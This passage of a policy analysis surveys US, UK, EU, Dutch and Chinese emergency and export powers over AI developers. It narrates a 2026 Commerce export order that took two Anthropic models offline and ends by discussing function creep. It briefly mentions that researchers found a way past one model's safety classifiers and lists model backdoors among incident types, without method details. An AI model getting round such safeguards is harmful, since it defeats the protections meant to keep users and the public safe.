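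The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to require one company to get a licence for a certain export, without issuing a public rule. The requirement binds the company as soon as it has notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the statutory basis as a finding that the activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce's regulations also allow these letters for some military and advanced-computing uses. The department has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. It does not publish the letters, although broader public restrictions often follow them.

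Export law can also affect what a developer does inside the United States. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a licence requirement could stop staff from working on their own employer's model.

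The regulations generally do not cover published software, so Commerce cannot easily use them against an open-weight model once it is public. It is also unclear whether a developer exports anything when a foreign customer uses a model that stays on an American server. Commerce's older guidance on cloud computing suggested that selling such access is not, in itself, an export of the software.

A company can apply for the licence or appeal within the Commerce Department, but it has few options outside it. Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which companies sue federal agencies for acting unreasonably. A company can still sue, mainly by claiming that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. A letter lasts until the department withdraws it. Outsiders are less likely to notice the use of this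 power than of any of the other American powers.

### Exclusion from government contracts

The supply-chain statutes let the government use its power as a customer. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if there is a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. The official must consult procurement staff, find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. If the official also chooses to limit what the government discloses about the decision, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to contest a lost contract.

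A later statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency and covers information technology more widely. The supplier normally receives notice and has 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security need. The agency must review each decision every year, and the supplier can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

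Neither statute lets the government stop a developer from selling to the public or control contractors' unrelated commercial business. A supply-chain risk designation can still affect that business, because a defence contractor that uses one AI system throughout its operations may find it simpler to drop the supplier altogether. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. The statutory definition fits a company infiltrated by a hostile state much better than it fits an American company that openly refuses certain uses of its product.

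### Secrecy orders and state governors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and a war or declared national emergency extends it automatically. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Several thousand orders are in force, but the Act is unlikely to restrain a frontier developer much, because the company can keep its training methods as trade secrets and never apply for a patent.

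State governors also have disaster powers. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, includes cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency. During an emergency, the governor can commandeer private property or personnel, with payment, though the law restricts taking over newspapers and broadcasters. The emergency has no fixed end date, but the governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. As written, this is a broader power to take over a developer's computers than the president has in peacetime, but a governor who tried to use it that way would soon face arguments that federal law or the Constitution forbade it. After the pandemic, many state legislatures also limited their governors' emergency powers. Thirty-five state constitutions contain Cold War provisions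 for keeping government running after an attack, which courts have almost never interpreted.

### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers some of the widest powers of any law discussed here, but also places some of the strictest limits on them. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and disruption of communications or energy supplies can qualify. The King, on ministers' advice, can then make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property without compensation. A senior minister can make the regulations instead if going through the King would cause serious delay. A government could use these powers to shut or seize a data centre.

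To make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the UK government would have to show that the need was urgent, that existing law might be too slow or too weak, and that the response was proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down. No government has used Part 2, and during the pandemic ministers relied instead on public health law and a new statute.

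The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, included a narrower power over data centres. It placed larger data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister, on national security grounds, direct regulated companies to act. Such a direction needs no declared emergency or prior vote in Parliament, so ministers would probably find it much easier to use than the 2004 Act.

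The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers sudden crises that disrupt trade or supply chains. If the European Commission proposes it, the Council, which represents national governments, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months and extend it. The Commission can then seek information from companies and ask them to prioritise orders for goods and services the crisis has made critical. A company may decline a priority request if it gives reasons, but once it accepts, the request overrides its other contracts. These powers might help a government obtain AI services in a crisis, but they don't provide a way to take a dangerous model off the market.

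The European Commission can recall a general-purpose AI model without declaring an emergency, but it has to base the recall on published rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk to the EU, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can go to the EU's courts. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. It gives them two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

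### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 on Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The Act lets a minister take measures to keep essential goods available in an emergency. Nexperia makes simple chips that car manufacturers use in huge numbers. It belongs to a Chinese company, Wingtech, and sends most of the chips it makes in Europe to China for packaging.

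On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Act, citing serious failings in Nexperia's management and a risk that Europe would lose the company's technology and production capacity. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, intellectual property or operations, or change key staff, without his approval. He did not take ownership, and ordinary production could continue. The day before, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Wingtech's.

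Separately, Nexperia's European managers had asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to intervene. The court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, on 1 October and placed control of nearly all the shares with an independent administrator on 7 October. China had banned exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plant on 4 October. The Dutch government did not announce its order until 12 October.

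The Chinese ban immediately led car manufacturers in several countries to warn of shortages, and some cut production. After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping on 30 October, Washington suspended its new rule on subsidiaries and Beijing began to exempt some civilian exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling this a gesture of goodwill after constructive talks with the Chinese authorities, but the court's measures stayed in place.

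The order lasted seven weeks and ended through diplomacy, not a court ruling or a vote. It also helped cause the shortage that the Act was meant to prevent, although China might have reacted to the court's decision alone. The case is an imperfect guide to AI because it is doubtful that a model counts as a good under a 1952 law. But the order was a veto over company decisions, and such a veto would work equally well against a developer that planned to move its weights or researchers abroad. A government that tried this would also need to consider which of the developer's facilities another state controlled.

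### China's emergency framework

China has added AI to its general system for managing disasters. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

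In September 2025, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines for incidents involving generative AI. The guidelines sort these incidents, which include cyberattacks written by AI and hidden backdoors in models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also describe what a provider should do in each phase, and recommend, for example, automated monitoring of what users type and what the model answers.

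The comparison with earthquakes may be a sign, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But a place on the list creates no new power, and the TC260 guidelines are not law. The Emergency Response Law does let governments requisition private property, with compensation. Rules from 2023 also require providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so the state can stop a model without an emergency. Zhang and colleagues say China's current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. They propose that regulators also require developers to commit in advance to particular safeguards for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A company can sue over some official acts, but Chinese courts are not independent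 of the Communist Party.

### The powers compared

Governments tend to use the powers with the fewest limits. Britain has never used the emergency powers in its Civil Contingencies Act 2004, while the US Commerce Department sends private letters fairly regularly. The difference may partly reflect how rare the worst emergencies are. But a dispute with one AI company would seldom meet the stricter triggers, so officials have good reason to look first at laws that require only a finding.

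| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it allows against an AI developer | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | An emergency, which the Act does not define | President | Nothing directly; it activates other statutes | One year, renewable | Congress, subject to veto; courts |
| US IEEPA | Declared emergency and a mainly foreign threat | President, usually through the Treasury | Block dealings with a foreign interest, except in informational materials | As long as the declared emergency | Congress, subject to veto; courts |
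| US Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Close or take over communication facilities, possibly including data centres | Until six months after the war or threat ends | Congress can end it early; courts can increase compensation |
| US Defense Production Act | Need to promote the national defence | President or an agency | Demand information, priority service and perhaps altered terms | Most powers expire on 11 December 2026 | Courts; Congress at each renewal |
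| US Export Control Reform Act | Commerce finding about an export or its use | Commerce Department | Require a licence for exports and for access by foreign staff | Until Commerce withdraws the requirement | The department; courts on narrow grounds |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Risk that an adversary could subvert a national security system | Secretary of Defense or a service head | Exclude it from certain defence contracts | No fixed end | Courts, with limits; Congress receives notice |
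| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Similar risk in federal information technology | Head of any federal agency | Exclude it from certain federal contracts | No fixed end; annual review | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| US Invention Secrecy Act | Harm to national security from publishing a patent application | Patent commissioner, on an agency's advice | Keep an invention secret and withhold the patent | One year, renewable; longer in war or emergency | Secretary of Commerce; courts on compensation |
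| California governor's disaster powers | Disaster or extreme peril | Governor | Commandeer property or personnel, with payment | Until the governor or legislature ends it | Legislature; courts |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage and urgent need | King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anything a statute could do, including seizure | Seven days without approval; 30 days at most, then new regulations | Parliament; courts |
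| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Sudden crisis that disrupts the internal market | Council, on the Commission's proposal | Seek information and priority supply | Six months, extendable | EU courts |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules or a serious risk to the EU | Commission | Test, restrict or recall a model; impose fines | No fixed end | EU courts |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Risk to essential goods in an emergency | Economics minister | Veto company decisions, if the Act reaches AI at all | One year in the Nexperia order | Dutch courts |
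| China's emergency framework | Incident or risk, graded by severity | State authorities | Require assessment before release; requisition property | Until the authorities end it | Higher authorities; courts without independence |

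## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence for two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made promises that extended to future models.

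### From voluntary review to shutdown

Under the executive order, a developer could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that officials had not yet built the testing process, which was not due to start until 31 July. According to Just Security, the administration also took credit in the order for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on American AI developers.

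On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms. It said it had also warned at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible.

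Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5.21 p.m., Washington time. The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

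The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones in service. Officials apparently intended this. According to thezvi, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei told Lutnick in a call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The newspaper cited people familiar with the call. If they are right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take a product off the American market, which export law gives him no direct power to do.

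### The legal theory

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries will use or obtain the item.

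These provisions apply only to items that export law covers, and the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another controlled item. A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI system to bring under these rules, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown's lawyers believe Commerce had never done before. The letter also did not identify which controlled items someone would need the models to develop, produce or use.

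There must also be an export. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national. A person who uses Fable 5 sends questions to a server and receives answers, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to describe this as a release of the model. When Commerce revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its older advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the same conclusion and are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought the department lacked that power.

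Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories use distillation, in which they put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this practice. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a close parallel. Engineers can, with effort, work back from a program's machine-readable object code to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why a model's answers should count as a release because of the possibility of laborious extraction when object code does not.

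The government has a better argument that does not depend on whether the model has been released. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an individual answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. Users plainly do receive answers. On this reading, Commerce could plausibly control dangerous answers, and it could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. However, the letter did not mention individual answers, and a foreigner has only potential access to the information in an answer that the model has not yet written.

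The worldwide reach of the order is harder still to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The published accounts of the letter give no reason for this. The most likely justification is that Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account, so a Chinese intelligence officer might have posed as a customer from anywhere. That would explain a ban on anonymous users, but not a ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew, or the administration's reported refusal to exempt Britain.

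The other provision has no list of countries, so it may better support a worldwide control. But Congress required an interagency process and public notice for identifying emerging technologies, as four members pointed out in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. Lutnick therefore seems to have relied on one provision for speed and the other for breadth, and neither is likely to support the whole order on its own.

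Commerce had the clearest authority to stop foreign employees from handling the weights, although nobody had accused those employees of anything. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could exclude the people needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce had the weakest authority over the order's main target, foreign customers who only asked the model questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued on this ground, among others.

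The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, IEEPA, which exempts informational materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it would have found it harder to act privately against a single company.

### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein reports. By Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach capabilities he compared to a working cyber weapon. The administration had then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that the export order was a reluctant last resort.

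In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the weakness as narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. By then, officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

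Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. In it, the company acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It added that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results hold, the reported weakness gave an attacker almost nothing new.

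Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. The security expert Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outsider to have read Amazon's report, said the report should never have led to an export control. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That account is in tension with Kessler's testimony to the committee. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. But CAISI could think the safeguards were strong overall and still want one gap closed.

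The evidence leans towards the government's claim that Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic neither mentions nor denies such a request in its two statements. thezvi, who considers the alleged weakness nonsense, accepts that the company refused and thinks it should have taken the model down while it argued its case. He also writes that officials first objected on the day of the order and gave Anthropic only 90 minutes' notice. If he is right, the refusal is weaker evidence of recklessness than Sacks suggests.

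Anthropic had also given officials some reason for alarm. When it introduced the first Mythos model, it said the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Even an unverified report that users could reach some of the same abilities through a public product would worry a cautious official. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that the government may stop an export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable defence of the order's first few days, but it becomes less convincing the longer the government has had to examine the evidence.

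The two sides may also have disagreed about what counts as a danger. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. A government could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or only whether the model has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. Under the second, it hardly matters that rival models can do the same, although a government that applied this test consistently would have had to restrict the rivals too. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. He also observes that it is easier to administer, which may draw agencies towards the broader kind of control.

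Lutnick did not say which test he had used. He cited a risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he gave no facts showing why these two models posed that risk. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, which lacked many of those safeguards by design. Diversion is a more natural concern for Mythos 5, but only vetted organisations could use it.

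Several other facts remain unverified. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evaluation is public. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House, while the Financial Times reported that he had discussed frontier models in general. Kessler would not confirm the Journal's report. According to another report, from a single source, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

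Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well.

### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington in the week after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, excerpted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5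 stayed in place.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as part of a wider shift in which governments care less about where a model's weights are and more about who may use its abilities. Export law deals with the location of the weights and has few rules about who may use the abilities.

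Meanwhile Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

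Lutnick's letter of 30 June also listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, according to the reporters Frenkel and Swanson. The company would look for security risks in its models and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

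Anthropic published a longer list of four commitments the same day:

- Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government "expanded early access to both the models and the safeguards that accompany them".
- It will quickly notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and show officials its threat reports before publication.
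- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the June order cannot account for all of them. But the offers of computing power and dedicated staff go well beyond fixing one weakness in one model.

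### The order as leverage

Under the executive order of 2 June, giving the government early access to models was voluntary. Four weeks later, Anthropic had promised early access to its most important future models, while Lutnick kept open the option of restoring the controls. It is unclear whether he could treat a failure to provide early access as a breach, because the published summaries of his letter mention only protocols and standards. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. The government also set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. Since the company cannot be sure what would count as a breach, it has good reason to agree to requests it might otherwise refuse.

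The lack of a published standard gave Lutnick much of his bargaining power. If Commerce had stated in advance which weaknesses justify a ban and which repairs end it, Anthropic could have made the repair, shown its test results and demanded the licence under that rule. Without a published standard, only Lutnick could decide when Anthropic had done enough, and he could ask for things unrelated to the original weakness.

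Delay also favoured the government. Anthropic lost customers' goodwill every day the models were offline, and it had recently filed confidentially to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A lawsuit would have been slow and would have antagonised the department whose approval Anthropic needed. But the government was under pressure too, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

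There is a case for handling such incidents by negotiation. A detailed standard written in advance might have omitted the weakness that later appeared, and talks between engineers produced a specific repair within three weeks. The controls ended soon after the repair, as one would expect if the government was really concerned about the weakness. But Lutnick could have negotiated without an open-ended letter by naming the fault privately, stating what test a repair had to pass, and setting a date on which the order would lapse.

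Kessler showed in July that the government expected the order to influence other companies. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

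On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said that it would first offer a preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, at the administration's request (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The wider release followed in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the preview "government-mandated", but the other accounts describe a request, and none mentions a formal order.

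Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI agreed willingly or because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. The executive order encouraged this kind of staged release, and OpenAI said it was helping the administration develop the process. But the request came while Anthropic's main product was offline under an order that Commerce could quickly have copied for OpenAI. Because this was a request, OpenAI also had no order to challenge.

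Commerce had issued no general rule on access to frontier models when Kessler testified. He expected the government to develop more rules and pointed to the executive order as the current framework, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could define the technical features that concern it and publish a control in an existing temporary category of the export list. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence. Hoefer warns that without a published standard, individual decisions can add up to a de facto rule that nobody has openly debated.

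By September, relations had improved. At a meeting of G20 ministers, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic, and explained why in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026): "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

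## How the purpose of an emergency power widens

The purpose of an emergency power can widen without any change to the law behind it. The June 2026 order, for example, concerned a weakness in one AI model but ended with promises about future models. Officials may stretch a definition, adopt a secret reading of a statute, reuse data collected for something else, or apply the power to people its authors did not have in mind. A legislature that guards against one of these may miss the others.

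### Creep and open extension

Legislatures often widen laws for good reasons, so anyone who complains of "creep" has to explain what was wrong with the change. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity."

The change has to be transformative, meaning that the system starts doing a different kind of thing, not just more of the same. It also has to be imperceptible, so that it looks like one more small step. In the abstract of a talk at Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops explains that creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion, so they don't discuss it.

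Koops wrote about data systems, but his idea of creep also applies to legal powers. An extension is open if officials say that they are adding a purpose, give reasons for that purpose instead of relying on the old ones, and leave the decision to someone entitled to make it. Otherwise it is creep, even if the new use is sensible. His definition is narrower than the earlier one of mission creep, which covers any growth beyond the original reason, whether or not anyone debated it.

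An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like Koops's treat creep as an exception. It argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, because they are built to take on new functions. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, also considers creep inherent in innovation, and asks governments to be open enough for citizens to compare the interests at stake. If they are right, the word "creep" is less useful as an accusation, but a legislature that can expect a power to grow has more reason to state its purpose in writing when granting it.

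### Elastic definitions

Some statutes let the executive act whenever a broad term applies. After each crisis, the legislature adds to the term's definition, and it rarely removes the additions later. Officials can then combine them to justify uses of the power that no legislature considered.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) traces how the act's definition of "national defense" grew. The original definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, military aid to allies and, more vaguely, any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense". By 1992 it included energy production, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009.

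Most of these additions followed a crisis. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, links the addition of energy to the oil crisis of the 1970s and that of critical infrastructure to the attacks of September 2001. The later terms are also defined through one another. National defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security. National security, for this purpose, includes economic security and public health. An official can therefore use these three definitions to interpret "national defence" as covering the general economy as well as military equipment.

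Presidents of both parties have used the Act broadly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 priority orders and contracts under it after the 2017 hurricanes. President Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open, and President Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. Mehra thinks both presidents went too far, because shoppers could buy other food and other brands.

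The Act's use for energy best shows how little the definition now rules out. Biden invoked the Act for clean energy, while the Trump administration has set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In October 2026 the administration also announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, relying on a presidential finding that gas capacity is critical to defence operations. A Republican congressman in a close race joined the announcement. The money came from a $1 billion fund. Congress wrote no further directions for the fund into the statute because doing so would have broken its budget rules.

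Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. The law professor Dan Farber points out that the political direction of its use could easily reverse, and jokes that a truly socialist president should read the Act's text carefully. The title of his article, *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026), refers to that text.

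By Koops's test, the definition grew mostly by open extension, because Congress voted for each addition and published it. Creep is more likely later, when an official applies the accumulated wording to something new. The members who added critical infrastructure in 2003 were thinking about terrorist attacks on power grids and banking networks. They did not decide whether the Act should also let the government supervise a new technology.

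Biden's executive order of October 2023 raised that question. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model do harm. The order relied on a section of the Act that lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration of this Act". The same section allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

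Mehra admits that this wording is broad, but argues that the discretion is tied to administering the Act, whose purpose is to secure the supply of critical goods. AI was not in short supply. She thinks Biden wanted the information to prepare future regulation, and she quotes passages from the order about fraud, bias and lost jobs to show how far it went beyond defence. A court might also have asked for a clear connection between the reports and the Act's purpose, as a federal appeals court did in 1996 when it reviewed a presidential order under a procurement law.

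The passages about fraud and jobs come from the order's opening statements of principle, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The reporting section was narrower, covering models that could pose a serious risk to security, economic security or public health. That wording closely follows the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. Defenders of the order could add that the government cannot judge what an industry can contribute to defence without knowing what its products do, and that Commerce had long used the same section for compulsory industry surveys. The reporting duty therefore fitted the Act's text fairly well, but it fitted the history less well because Congress had mainly wanted to secure production, not to find out whether products were dangerous.

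No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had completed a rule for regular reports. Rozenshtein observes that the precedent still makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. He also notes that Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, yet in February 2026 a Republican administration threatened to use the Act's far stronger power to compel companies.

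An argument about purpose may do little to limit the tools a government can use, as Mehra's own proposal shows. She would let a president require developers to evaluate and train their models to resist hostile uses such as cyberattacks on defence networks. That would serve national defence more directly than the reports Biden required, but it would also interfere more with the product.

### Secret interpretation

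Officials can widen a power without changing its published text by interpreting it more broadly and keeping that interpretation secret. To do this, they need a fairly broad statute and a forum that settles its meaning without hearing an opposing argument. The public and most legislators then debate the text without knowing the interpretation the government acts on.

Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to produce "any tangible things" for a terrorism or counter-espionage investigation. In 2006 Congress required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were relevant to the investigation. Most readers would have taken "tangible things" to mean items such as a hotel register or a car-hire agreement.

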